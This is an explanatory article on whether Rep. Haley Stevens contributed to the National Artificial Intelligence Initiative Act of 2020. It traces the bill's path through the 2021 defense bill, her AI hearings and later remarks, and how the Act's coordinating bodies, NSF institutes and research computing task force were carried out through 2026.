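# Haley Stevens and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020

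## How the Act became law and whose names are on it

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the Act) is the US law that organises federal AI research. It provides for a coordinating office in the White House and gives a legal basis to the AI research institutes that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds at universities. It also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, to work on AI standards and risk. Congress enacted it on January 1, 2021, as Division E of that year's defense bill.

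Haley Stevens, a Democrat from suburban Detroit, was then finishing her first term in the House of Representatives. She chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee), and the subcommittee's jurisdiction included both NSF and NIST. That position is the obvious reason to connect her with the Act, but her name is not on the bill the Act came from.

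### What a subcommittee chair controls

After winning the House majority in the 2018 elections, Democrats chose members new to the Science Committee to chair all five of its subcommittees. Thomas (2019), in *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership*, described Stevens as a specialist in economic development who had been chief of staff of the Obama administration's auto industry task force. Her subcommittee had jurisdiction over NSF, NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), computing and science education. Jurisdiction determines which House committee receives a bill and which members oversee an agency. Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, a member of the committee since 1993 and its senior Democrat since 2010, chaired the full committee.

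A subcommittee chair can call hearings and, with the staff, choose most of the witnesses. This work happens in public and produces transcripts, video and opening statements. *Rep. Stevens Convenes Subcommittee Hearing to Review National Science Foundation FY2020 Budget* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2019) and *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing with NIST Director Walter Copan* (Stevens, 2020) are typical examples. The second dates from March 11, 2020, the day before Johnson introduced the AI bill.

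Chairs can also shape drafts. When committee staff circulate a text, a chair may ask for a clause on an agency she oversees, which the lawyers then add or leave out. The public learns little of this unless someone mentions it later in a speech or committee report. There is therefore much more evidence of any subcommittee chair's work in hearings than of her work on drafts.

### From H.R. 6216 to Division E

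The House bill behind the Act, H.R. 6216, drew on two proposals from 2019. In April, Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act (the GrAITR Act), which proposed spending $1.6 billion over ten years through agencies including NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy. In May, Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which proposed $2.2 billion over five years, a national coordination office and university research centres. H.R. 6216 resembled the Senate bill closely enough that the software trade group BSA praised it under the Senate bill's name in an endorsement on the House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020).

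Johnson introduced H.R. 6216 on March 12, 2020, which made her its sponsor. The official record, U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), lists five members who formally added their names as cosponsors that day: Frank Lucas of Oklahoma (the committee's ranking member, or senior Republican), Jerry McNerney, Pete Olson, Lipinski and Randy Weber.

McLaughlin (2020), in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*, put the bill's size at nearly $6.5 billion over five years and called it the most ambitious attempt by Congress so far to advance AI. He was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that endorsed the bill. H.R. 6216 was an authorization bill, so it could not have supplied any money by itself. Congress funds most programmes in two steps. An authorization permits a programme and sets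 a spending level for it, and a separate law, called an appropriation, provides the money. Appropriators are free to provide less than the authorized sum, or nothing.

LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) shows no action on H.R. 6216 after it was referred to the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. The committee never marked up the bill, meaning that members never met to amend it and vote on it. It therefore produced no committee report, which would normally recount the hearings and the reasoning behind the bill. The markup record and the committee report are usually the most helpful sources for finding out who contributed what to a bill, so individual contributions to H.R. 6216 are harder to trace.

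The bill's text moved instead through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Towell (2021), in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, counts the one for fiscal year 2021 as the 61st in a row. Since the NDAA is close to certain to pass, members often attach other bills to it. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, was well placed to do so because she chaired the Science Committee's space subcommittee, cosponsored H.R. 6216, and sat on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the NDAA.

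Horn offered the substance of H.R. 6216 as an amendment at the Armed Services markup. The House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020) credits her with this, while Johnson calls the text "language developed in our Committee". Horn gave a similar account in her opinion article for The Hill, *The US's investment in AI is lagging*, describing the amendment as hers and the underlying bill as Johnson's and Lucas's.

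She returned to the provisions when the NDAA reached the House floor, this time to add spending levels. For example, the Congressional Record (2020) for July 20 contains a Horn amendment authorizing $64 million for NIST's part of the work in fiscal year 2021. The House passed the NDAA the next day.

The Senate passed a different version in November, so the two chambers formed a conference, a temporary joint committee, to agree on a common text. According to LegiScan's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021), the Speaker appointed three members from the Science Committee to work on parts of the House bill, including Division E: Johnson, Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey and Mike Garcia of California. Horn took part on behalf of the Armed Services Committee. Stevens was not on the conference committee.

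The main steps and votes were these:

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2020 | House Armed Services Committee approves the NDAA | 56–0 |
| July 21, 2020 | House passes it (roll call 152) | 295–125 |
| November 16, 2020 | Senate passes its own version | voice vote |
| December 8, 2020 | House agrees to the conference report (roll call 238) | 335–78, 1 present |
| December 11, 2020 | Senate agrees to the conference report | 84–13 |
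| December 23, 2020 | President Trump vetoes the bill | – |
| December 28, 2020 | House overrides the veto (roll call 253) | 322–87 |
| January 1, 2021 | Senate overrides the veto; the bill becomes Public Law 116-283 | 81–13 |

Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI. Defense Daily's *Congress Overrides Trump's Veto Of The FY '21 NDAA* links the veto to a provision on renaming military bases that honour Confederate leaders. Trump had also wanted the bill to repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Both chambers easily exceeded the two-thirds majority needed for an override. The override, the first of his presidency, made the AI provisions law along with the rest of the bill.

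### The names on H.R. 6216

LegiScan lists 17 sponsors and cosponsors of H.R. 6216, eleven Democrats and six Republicans. The list does not include Stevens, but it does include Jim Baird of Indiana, who was the ranking Republican on her subcommittee.

The list matches the count in AIP's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), a bill summary from the American Institute of Physics, which gives ten Democratic and six Republican cosponsors in addition to Johnson, the sponsor. The official record of the introduction confirms the first six names. AIP does not name the eleven members who signed later, but its party counts match the list's, so the list is unlikely to be missing a Democrat.

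Stevens's absence looks less odd given that two of the other four Democrats who took over Science subcommittees in 2019, Sherrill and Lizzie Fletcher, did not sign the bill either, though Horn and Conor Lamb did. Lipinski, who had an AI bill of his own, was on H.R. 6216 from the start. He had been ranking member of Stevens's subcommittee in the preceding Congress, as the House Science Committee's *Subcommittee on Research and Technology* shows. The bill also covered areas outside that subcommittee, including funding levels for AI research at the Department of Energy, which belonged to Lamb's subcommittee, so it was natural for the leaders of the full committee to introduce it.

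Stevens was neither the sponsor nor a cosponsor of H.R. 6216, so it would be wrong to call her an author of the bill in any formal sense. Cosponsoring takes a member almost no effort, and House rules allow it until the last committee with the bill has reported it. No committee ever reported H.R. 6216, so members could add their names for the rest of the Congress, more than nine months. A missed deadline therefore does not explain her absence from the list.

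Stevens never cosponsored H.R. 6216, but that doesn't show that she did no work on the Act. From July onwards, the version moving through Congress was in the NDAA, so cosponsoring H.R. 6216 after that would have changed nothing. Cosponsorship is also a poor guide to who worked on a text. Sherrill never cosponsored H.R. 6216 either, yet she was one of the three Science Committee members whom the Speaker sent to negotiate the final version.

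The public thanks from the time also don't establish whether Stevens helped to write the bill. In the statement on its introduction (House Science Committee Republicans, 2020), Johnson thanks Lucas for joining her in its "development and introduction", along with the many stakeholders who gave advice. Amazon Web Services, IBM and Workday also name Johnson and Lucas in their endorsements. When the House approved the conference report in December, the two leaders issued a joint statement (House Science Committee Republicans, 2020) in which they thanked the Senate Commerce Committee, the Armed Services Committees and "many other Committees", but no individual member. Statements of this kind usually credit leaders, so the omission of Stevens, a subcommittee chair, is only weak evidence that she did not help to write the bill. A claim that she did would need support from other sources.

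### Stevens and the defense bill

The NDAA gave every member of the House another chance to affect the AI provisions, by amendment. The House Rules Committee's *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) lists the floor amendments that members submitted, with their sponsors. Among the first 640 entries Stevens's name is on six, each time behind another member's:

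- Three concern PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. One would raise the authorization for a federal health study from $10 million to $15 million, another would commission a broader study through the National Academies, and the third is a package of clean-up measures and limits on exposure.
- One expresses the view of Congress on violence along the border between China and India.
- One offers federal incentives for making semiconductors in the United States.
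- One creates a national supply-chain database for small and mid-size manufacturers. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of advisory centres that NIST supports, would run it.

The database and the semiconductor measure fit Stevens's background as a former manufacturing-policy official, and the database involves an agency that her subcommittee oversaw. None of the six deals with the AI Initiative. The list continues past entry 640, so the count is incomplete.

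Other members tried to change the AI provisions. Horn and Olson submitted the amendment on spending levels. Yvette Clarke of New York, who was not a cosponsor of H.R. 6216, proposed with two Democratic colleagues to add combating algorithmic bias against protected classes of people to the mandate of the bodies that the Act would create. The Rules Committee cleared both amendments for the floor.

LegiScan gives only vote totals for the NDAA, so it does not show how Stevens voted at any of the three stages in the House. Her votes are in the House's own lists for roll calls 152, 238 and 253. Even three votes in favour would be weak evidence of her view of the AI provisions, because the bill authorized some $741 billion in defense spending and the House never held a separate recorded vote on Division E.

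## What Stevens said and asked, 2019 to 2026

Stevens's hearings are a better guide to her views on AI than her votes on a defense bill. In the nine months before Johnson introduced H.R. 6216, Stevens took part in three hearings that dealt with AI and chaired two of them.

### The ethics hearing of June 2019

On June 26, 2019, Johnson chaired a full Science Committee hearing on the social and ethical effects of AI. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Science Committee, 2019), lists four witnesses. Meredith Whittaker had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, and Jack Clark was policy director of OpenAI. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had tested commercial face-analysis systems for racial and gender bias. Georgia Tourassi directed the health data institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

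Stevens was the last member to ask questions. Drawing on Buolamwini's testimony that society had arrived "overconfident and underprepared", she asked each witness how the country was underprepared for AI.

Whittaker replied that much of what people know about AI comes from marketing by the companies that sell it, and that no public body checks whether the products work as advertised. She wanted truth-in-advertising law to cover AI. Buolamwini warned that systems trained on data from an unequal society would fail the people that society had already marginalised. Tourassi expected programmers to keep writing code faster than governments could write rules, so she asked for continuous testing of datasets and AI systems, including after release.

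Clark's answer came closest to NIST's later duties under the Act. He said that society did not know where the technology was going, and that most of the data on its development came from industry, which had its own biases. He therefore wanted the government to build systems to "measure, assess, and forecast" AI.

But Clark had already made the same case that morning. His opening statement proposed that the government invest in its own testing of AI, possibly through NIST. He also told Don Beyer of Virginia that the country had nothing like weather forecasting for technical progress. Jerry McNerney, who would cosponsor H.R. 6216 on its first day, asked him about NIST standards and said they sounded like a good idea. Clark replied that a government body could gather existing research on bias and build test suites, and that loose standards could develop from those. Stevens's question let him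 argue for government measurement again, but she did not introduce the idea to the committee.

She used her remaining time to point to H. Res. 153, a resolution on AI ethics that she had cosponsored. Brenda Lawrence, another Michigan Democrat, introduced it on February 27, 2019, with eight original cosponsors, including Stevens and Lipinski (U.S. House of Representatives, *Supporting the development of guidelines for ethical development of artificial intelligence*, 2019). The resolution would have put the House on record in favour of ethical guidelines for AI with ten aims, including explainable systems, protection of personal data, oversight of automated decisions, opportunities for meaningful work, and the safety and control of AI "now and in the future".

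The resolution shows that Stevens had taken an interest in AI policy within two months of entering Congress, before Lipinski and the three senators introduced their bills. It had no legal force, and she called it only a step in the right direction. It was not an early draft of the Act, since it contains nothing on research institutes, a coordinating office or NIST.

The June transcript also shows that, before Stevens held her own hearing on AI, the committee's leaders had already decided to write a bill. Baird, the senior Republican present, announced that the committee would work over the next few months on bipartisan legislation to support a national AI strategy. Lucas said the same in his written statement and named Johnson as the person he expected to work with.

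### AI and work, September 2019

Stevens chaired that hearing on September 24, 2019. She opened with a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities, according to the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2019). Yet companies in her district were telling her they could not fill their vacancies. She expected AI to change jobs more often than it eliminated them, and wanted workers at every level to have the training to keep up.

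She then listed questions for researchers: how employers could keep workers safe alongside robots, whether employers would routinely use AI to monitor staff, and how to weigh privacy against productivity. She also asked how the country could better understand the labour outlook, so that government, companies, colleges and workers could plan.

Her four witnesses came from a federal agency, a university, a staffing company and a community college:

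- Arthur Lupia headed NSF's directorate for the social sciences. He described a research programme that studies workers, workplaces and technology together. One project was developing an exoskeleton that also feeds information to its wearer through augmented reality.
- Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected a restructuring of work and not mass unemployment. A radiologist's job, for example, consists of 27 distinct tasks. Machine learning had become good at reading medical images but was of little use for counselling patients. He was more worried about inequality and about productivity growth, which had fallen from 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3% since 2005.
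- Rebekah Kowalski of ManpowerGroup presented a study that had identified 165 new or substantially changed roles in manufacturing. Employers struggled to predict their staffing needs more than a year ahead, she said.
- Sue Ellspermann, president of Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, proposed letting states spend part of their unemployment insurance funds on retraining people before they lost their jobs. Indiana's fund had a surplus of $900 million.

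Stevens's own questions were mostly practical. She asked Lupia about an NSF award to the University of Michigan for research on people and robots working together on construction sites. He said much depended on trust, because a worker who overrides a robot too early disrupts the process, while one who waits too long may let it make a serious mistake. She asked Kowalski how job descriptions could keep pace with changing skills, and she asked all four witnesses how to balance technical training with soft skills.

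She also raised ethics with Brynjolfsson. He explained that a system trained on human decisions about hiring, loans or parole can repeat or amplify the biases in them, and that the reasons for its recommendations are hard to see. Researchers can find such biases by varying the inputs and comparing the outputs, so these biases may be easier to correct than human ones. Kowalski added that companies were spreading responsibility for these decisions across their legal, risk and technology departments, and would need someone who was clearly responsible for them.

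Baird arrived late and gave his opening statement after the witnesses had spoken. He repeated, almost word for word, his June announcement that the committee would work on bipartisan AI legislation. Because he had first announced this before Stevens's hearing, his statement is not evidence that the hearing prompted the bill. The hearing could still have influenced the bill's contents, and Stevens said in closing that the testimony would guide the committee. She also promised to share it with a task force on the future of work run by the New Democrats, a group of centrist House members to which she belonged.

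### The NIST hearing of March 2020

Stevens's third hearing, on March 11, 2020, was about renewing NIST's authorization. She mentioned AI once in her opening statement, in a list of important industries that also included quantum computing and the bioeconomy. She gave much more time to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose Michigan centre had helped clients create or keep nearly 11,000 jobs. She called President Trump's budget request "destructive". It would have abolished the partnership and cut NIST's programmes by over 30%, a saving of $316 million.

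In his written testimony, *Reauthorization of the National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Copan, 2020), NIST director Walter Copan described an effort to define and measure what makes an AI system trustworthy, including its accuracy, reliability, privacy, robustness and explainability. In December 2019 NIST had published a study of how well face-recognition software identified people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. It planned a facility for testing the vulnerabilities of AI systems and a workshop on bias in face and speech recognition. Twelve of its experts were working on the joint AI committee of the two main international standards bodies.

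Nextgov's *NIST Works on the Industries of the Future* reports that the budget request would have cut NIST's funding from more than $1 billion to $738 million while doubling the agency's funding for AI. Copan told the subcommittee that much work remained on tools for understanding AI programs and on standards for using them in a trustworthy and ethical way.

The timing limits how much this hearing could have contributed to the Act. H.R. 6216 was introduced the next day with a title on NIST's AI activities, which the drafters must have written before Copan testified. His testimony could have affected later changes to the text. Stevens's opening statement does not mention a coming AI bill. Copan's testimony shows that NIST was already working on trustworthy AI. Under a 2019 executive order, NIST had to plan for federal involvement in AI standards, and it published the plan that August. The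 Act later gave this work a statutory basis.

### Tracing one provision: the workforce study

If Stevens's hearings influenced the Act, they most likely influenced its provision on AI and jobs. The table of contents in the text of H.R. 6216 published by U.S. Congress lists section 105 as a study of AI's impact on the workforce by the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science. The study requirement became part of the Act.

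The idea seems to go back to the June 2019 hearing, where Sherrill asked how AI would affect jobs in different regions, sectors and groups of people. Clark replied that nobody had the data to answer her. He said the country needed "a real study" of what AI was doing to the economy before it decided what to teach children. When Sherrill asked what such a study should focus on, Clark suggested looking at which technologies in development could spread through the economy and the effects of automation that had already happened, such as in image analysis.

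Three months later Stevens held her subcommittee hearing on AI and work, and asked how to get a better picture of the labour outlook. Sherrill was a member of the subcommittee. Less than six months after the hearing, the study was in the House bill. The National Academies published their report in 2024 under the same title as Stevens's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Brynjolfsson, one of her witnesses, co-chaired the committee that wrote it. The report found that the country needed better measurement of how AI affects workers, much as Clark had told Sherrill five years earlier.

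There is little evidence of a causal link. Nobody proposes a National Academies study in the spoken record of the September hearing. Lupia described NSF projects that were collecting data in states including Georgia and West Virginia to predict how jobs would change, and Brynjolfsson wanted more research on future skills, but neither asked Congress to commission a report.

Brynjolfsson's later role adds little evidence either. He and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell co-chaired the new study, but they had already co-chaired a National Academies study of information technology and the workforce, published in 2017. That experience is enough to explain his selection. The shared title is also weak evidence, because "the future of work" was a stock phrase by 2019.

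Concern about AI and jobs also predated Stevens's time in Congress. In June 2018 her subcommittee, then led by the Republican Barbara Comstock, held a joint session with the energy subcommittee, recorded in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). IPWatchdog reported that the discussion centred on how AI might help or harm the American workforce and society. Early in 2019, before Clark's exchange with Sherrill, Darren Soto of Florida introduced the AI JOBS Act, which would have required the Labor Department to report on AI's effects on workers.

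Several members more closely involved with H.R. 6216 had shown the same interest. At the June hearing, Lamb asked how employers might use AI to control their staff, and Horn asked what Congress could do about AI in the workplace. Both later cosponsored the bill, and Horn added its text to the NDAA. In a written statement for Stevens's September hearing, Johnson, the bill's sponsor, called the effect on the workforce one of the primary concerns about AI and argued that research should inform how employers adopt AI.

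Stevens probably helped keep the subject on the committee's agenda, and her hearing gave the drafters relevant testimony. But the bill could easily have included the study without her. A draft, a staff email or a later account by someone involved would be much stronger evidence of her influence than the order of events.

### How she has credited the Act

Stevens has discussed the Act at several hearings since it became law, usually describing it as the committee's work. On September 29, 2022, she chaired a hearing on managing the risks of AI. In her prepared remarks, *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on Managing the Risks* (2022), she said that "this Committee led the development" of the Act. She then said that "we" had instructed NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, its voluntary guidance on the risks of AI systems.

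She claimed more credit for other legislation. In the same paragraph she said she was "proud to secure" provisions on trustworthy AI in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and authorises federal research programmes. She also called a bill on privacy technologies "my" act.

The documents support the difference in wording. H.R. 4609, a bill to renew NIST's programmes, already had a section on AI when the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) published its text. Stevens then offered a complete replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 4609* (2021), under the title National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future Act. That title is now the heading of a subchapter of federal law. One section of the subchapter, in the unofficial copy in Congress.wiki's *Artificial intelligence*,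 requires the director of NIST to carry out the activities of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and to expand the agency's scientific staff and research infrastructure for AI.

A text with Stevens's name on it appears to have contributed to the AI provisions of the 2022 law. That law also connects her to the Act more definitely than anything from 2020 does, because the section under her bill's title reinforced NIST's duty to carry out the Act.

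Her later remarks are similar. In *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Risk Management* (2023), she called the Act "a Science Committee product". She came closest to claiming a share of the credit for herself in February 2024. In *Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on the Promise of AI* (2024), she mentioned her work with colleagues in both parties, then said she was "proud that we led the development" of the Act. She praised it for authorizing NSF to lead the AI research institutes and for setting up the task force that studied a national AI research resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data.

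Stevens's choice of pronoun is limited evidence of her role. Staff usually help write opening statements, and crediting the committee is a common courtesy. Brian Babin, the Republican who now chairs the Science Committee, used almost the same wording about the Act in January 2026. Still, politicians have good reason to claim credit for a successful law, and Stevens did so for the CHIPS and Science Act moments before she credited the committee for the 2020 Act. Her wording counts against the idea that she saw herself as a principal author, though she could still have had a smaller role in drafting it.

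Stevens made all these remarks well after the Act had passed. It is unclear whether she commented on it while Congress was considering it. If she did, the statement is most likely in her press releases or in the Congressional Record for March, July or December 2020, and it would be better evidence than her later recollections.

### Defending NIST in 2026

On January 14, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, testified before the Research and Technology Subcommittee about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In her prepared remarks, *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan* (2026), Stevens, by then the subcommittee's ranking member, criticized a proposal to cut NIST's budget by $325 million and eliminate more than 500 jobs from its laboratory programme. She argued that the cuts would hinder the agency's work on AI and weaken standards for cybersecurity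 and privacy. She called NIST the "little agency that could" and mentioned that she had once worked for it.

The statement does not name the Act, although it praises the CHIPS and Science Act, which she said many of those present had helped to write. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) shows that it was Babin who brought up the Act in the hearing. He also asked Kratsios about the administration's plan to revise the AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known NIST document to result from the Act. Stevens asked about manufacturing. She wanted Kratsios to commit to keeping the Manufacturing Extension Partnership and the Manufacturing USA research institutes at the centre of a new national strategy, but he said only that he would like to discuss the programmes with the Commerce Department.

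Kratsios later told Babin that AI was the one area where the administration had kept its proposed funding consistent. He was speaking of federal research generally and gave no figure for NIST, so his statement does not refute Stevens's claim that the cuts would harm the agency's AI work. In a similar budget dispute in 2020, she opposed a cut of almost the same size, though the same request would have doubled NIST's AI funding. Both times she defended the agency as a whole, and manufacturing above all, with AI as one of several reasons to fund it.

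Stevens narrowly lost Michigan's Democratic Senate primary in August 2026 (Mollman, *Democrats turn on Haley Stevens after Mike Rogers endorsement*, 2026). Her House term ends on January 3, 2027.

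## Federal coordination and the NSF institutes

When Stevens praised the Act in 2024, she singled out the NSF institutes and the task force on computing for researchers. The institutes and much of the coordination the Act required already existed when it passed. The White House had set up a committee of agency officials on AI in May 2018, and President Trump had launched an American AI Initiative by executive order in February 2019. The Act wrote these arrangements into statute, added an advisory committee and the task force, and set deadlines and spending levels.

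### The Initiative and its coordinating bodies

The enacted text, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2020), requires the President to run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative until January 1, 2031, ten years after the Act became law. The Initiative is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI research, make it the world leader in trustworthy AI and prepare the workforce. It must also coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

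That last purpose was not in the House bill, H.R. 6216, which as introduced referred instead to maximizing the benefits of AI "for all American people". The House bill also excluded the Defense Department from its definition of the agencies that could fund institutes, a restriction the enacted text does not contain. The move into a defense bill probably explains both changes.

The Act requires OSTP to house a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office and appoint its director. The office supports the Initiative's committees, acts as the government's contact point on AI research, consults outside groups and helps agencies adopt the results. Other agencies may lend it staff. The Act gives the office no funding authorization of its own and no power over any agency's research. OSTP only has to send Congress a yearly estimate of what the office needs and what each agency will contribute.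 ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office* reports that OSTP opened the office days before the first Trump administration ended in January 2021.

An interagency committee does the planning. The OSTP director co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Department of Energy, and the second co-chair changes every year. H.R. 6216 listed the member agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, but under the Act an agency joins only if its head and the OSTP director agree that it should.

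The committee had to write a strategic plan for AI research by January 1, 2023, and must update it at least every three years. Each year it proposes a joint budget to the Office of Management and Budget, which can reject it. It must also report the AI spending of six departments and agencies to 15 congressional committees within 90 days of the President's annual budget request.

The Act allowed OSTP to designate an existing committee for this role instead of creating one, and the White House's 2018 Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence evidently fills it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the government's AI bodies in September 2025. It says the Select Committee has the same rotating chairs that the Act prescribes and receives support from the Initiative Office.

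The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. They give nonbinding advice to the President and the Initiative Office on 13 subjects, including the balance of funding, legal accountability for AI systems and progress towards artificial general intelligence. A subcommittee covers AI in law enforcement, including face recognition.

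### Deadlines and the state of the bodies in 2026

The advisory committee's first report was due by January 1, 2022. According to ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee*, the department set up the committee in 2021, but GAO dates its establishment to April 2022, after the report was due.

The updated strategic plan for AI research and development was also late. The Biden administration published it in May 2023, almost five months after the deadline, which made the next update due by May 2026. NSF asked the public for ideas in April 2025. In January 2026, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for the hearing with Kratsios, still described the new plan as something for OSTP to publish. It is unclear whether OSTP met the May deadline.

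GAO's 2025 review lists the Initiative Office and the advisory committee among ten bodies with a role in federal AI. It describes their duties but not their recent work. OSTP officials declined to meet with the auditors but sent written comments.

The advisory committee's last clear sign of activity was on January 28, 2025, when members voted to approve a draft report for the incoming Trump administration with ten priority areas for AI policy (Akin Gump, *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues for the Trump Administration*, 2025). Federal advisory committees normally expire after two years unless the government renews them, but the Act exempts this one, so it can be inactive and still legally exist. As of late 2026, both bodies still have a legal basis, but there is little public evidence of what either is doing.

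### What the Act added to the institutes

NSF opened its competition for AI research institutes in 2019 and announced the first seven in August 2020, four months before the Act became law. The Act therefore authorized the programme, as Stevens said, but did not create it.

Under the Act, NSF's director "shall establish" a programme to fund a network of institutes, which NSF had previously done by choice. This duty is subject to the availability of appropriations, so Congress can still end the programme by not funding it. The heads of the Energy and Commerce departments, and of every other federal agency, may also fund institutes, alone or together. This confirmed existing practice, because the Agriculture Department had already paid for two of the first seven.

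The Act also requires each institute to focus on either one sector, such as health, farming or manufacturing, or a problem common to all AI systems, such as trustworthiness. An institute focused on one sector must also study the ethical, safety and security implications of using AI there. Every institute must involve public and private partners, support research across several universities and disciplines, and train students and workers. Institutes may spend their awards on datasets, computing, software engineers or testbeds where users can try AI systems before deployment.

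Each agency decides who may apply, but all recipients must be in the United States. Awards last five years, and an institute can apply for further five-year periods. The competition is open, and reviewers from inside and outside government judge the applications. Agencies must avoid paying two institutes for substantially the same work.

The Act's clearest addition is a requirement that NSF set up a network to coordinate research across the institutes. NSF began piloting one in 2022. The University of California, Davis, leads the permanent version, the AI Institutes Virtual Organization (NSF AIVO).

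NSF's *National AI Research Institutes* (2023) maps the awards of 2020, 2021 and 2023, and NSF has announced two more rounds. The sums below include money from partner agencies, companies and foundations.

| Round | Institutes | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 7 | $140 million |
| July 2021 | 11 | $220 million |
| May 2023 | 7 | $140 million |
| September 2024 | 2, both in astronomy | $40 million |
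| July 2025 | 5, plus the Davis hub | $100 million |

A typical institute thus receives about $20 million, or $4 million a year. The partners in 2023 included the departments of Agriculture, Education, Defense and Homeland Security, as well as IBM, according to NSF. In 2025 they were Capital One and Intel, and the institutes' subjects ranged from mental health to drug development.

The 2025 round brought the network to 29 institutes. The earlier rounds add up to 27, so only two of the five awards can have gone to new institutes. The other three presumably renewed five-year awards from 2020 that were expiring.

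One of the original seven institutes, at the University of Oklahoma, works on trustworthy AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. Its projects include a model that predicts fog on the Texas coast, where poor visibility can stop ships from entering port. Physical and computer scientists build such models, while social scientists interview forecasters about what would make them rely on an AI prediction. The institute closely fits the Act's definition, although NSF chose it before the Act became law.

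### What Congress authorized and what NSF spent

The Act's authorizations for NSF rise by 5% a year, and those for the Department of Energy by 7%:

| Fiscal year | NSF | Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $868.0 million | $200.0 million |
| 2022 | $911.4 million | $214.0 million |
| 2023 | $957.0 million | $229.0 million |
| 2024 | $1,004.8 million | $245.0 million |
| 2025 | $1,055.1 million | $262.2 million |
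| Total | $4,796.3 million | $1,150.1 million |

NSF's total is about three-quarters of the nearly $6.5 billion that McLaughlin estimated for H.R. 6216 as a whole. The Act also authorized $10 million for an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and separate sums for NIST. The authorizations came too late to guide appropriations for fiscal year 2021, because Congress had passed that year's spending law in December 2020.

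NSF's authorization covers AI research and education in general. Besides ordinary research grants, it includes money for universities to recruit AI faculty, fellowships in technology ethics, and a five-year trial of faster grants for urgent topics. The section on institutes doesn't specify an amount. The five rounds of institute awards total $640 million, including money from partners and money payable after 2025, so the institutes account for only a small part of the funding Congress authorized for NSF.

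NSF's actual spending on AI is harder to establish, because Congress funds the agency mainly through broad accounts for research and education rather than a single appropriation for AI. The interagency committee's annual reports should contain the figures. Granted AI, a service for grant applicants, puts NSF's spending on all AI-related programmes at over $700 million a year, but this number is rough, second-hand and not tied to a particular year. If it is about right, NSF spent less than the Act authorized in every year, and the gap may have been around $350 million by 2025.

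The Act's authorizations ended with fiscal year 2025. Congress can keep funding the programmes without renewing them, as it often does for other agencies, but the Act no longer sets a target for NSF's spending on AI.

### The research computing task force and its successors

University researchers often can't afford the computing power that AI companies use. To address this, H.R. 6216 called for a GAO report on computing needs. The provision changed between March and December 2020, and the enacted text has a task force instead.

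The task force had 12 members: four from the interagency committee, four from universities and four from private organisations. The directors of OSTP and NSF, or their deputies, led it. It had to assess whether the country should have a shared computing and data service for researchers, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and plan how to run it. The task force had no authority or money to build the service, and it was to dissolve 90 days after its final report.

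That report came out in January 2023 and recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not create the resource. President Biden ordered a pilot in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and NSF launched it in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. Companies including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft contributed. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot continued.

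Government Executive (2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a NAIRR operations centre with its counterpart at the University of Texas. In *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*, Bruch (2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years and says the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states. The centre will run a single national portal, train users and connect them with computers and data that agencies, universities and companies supply.

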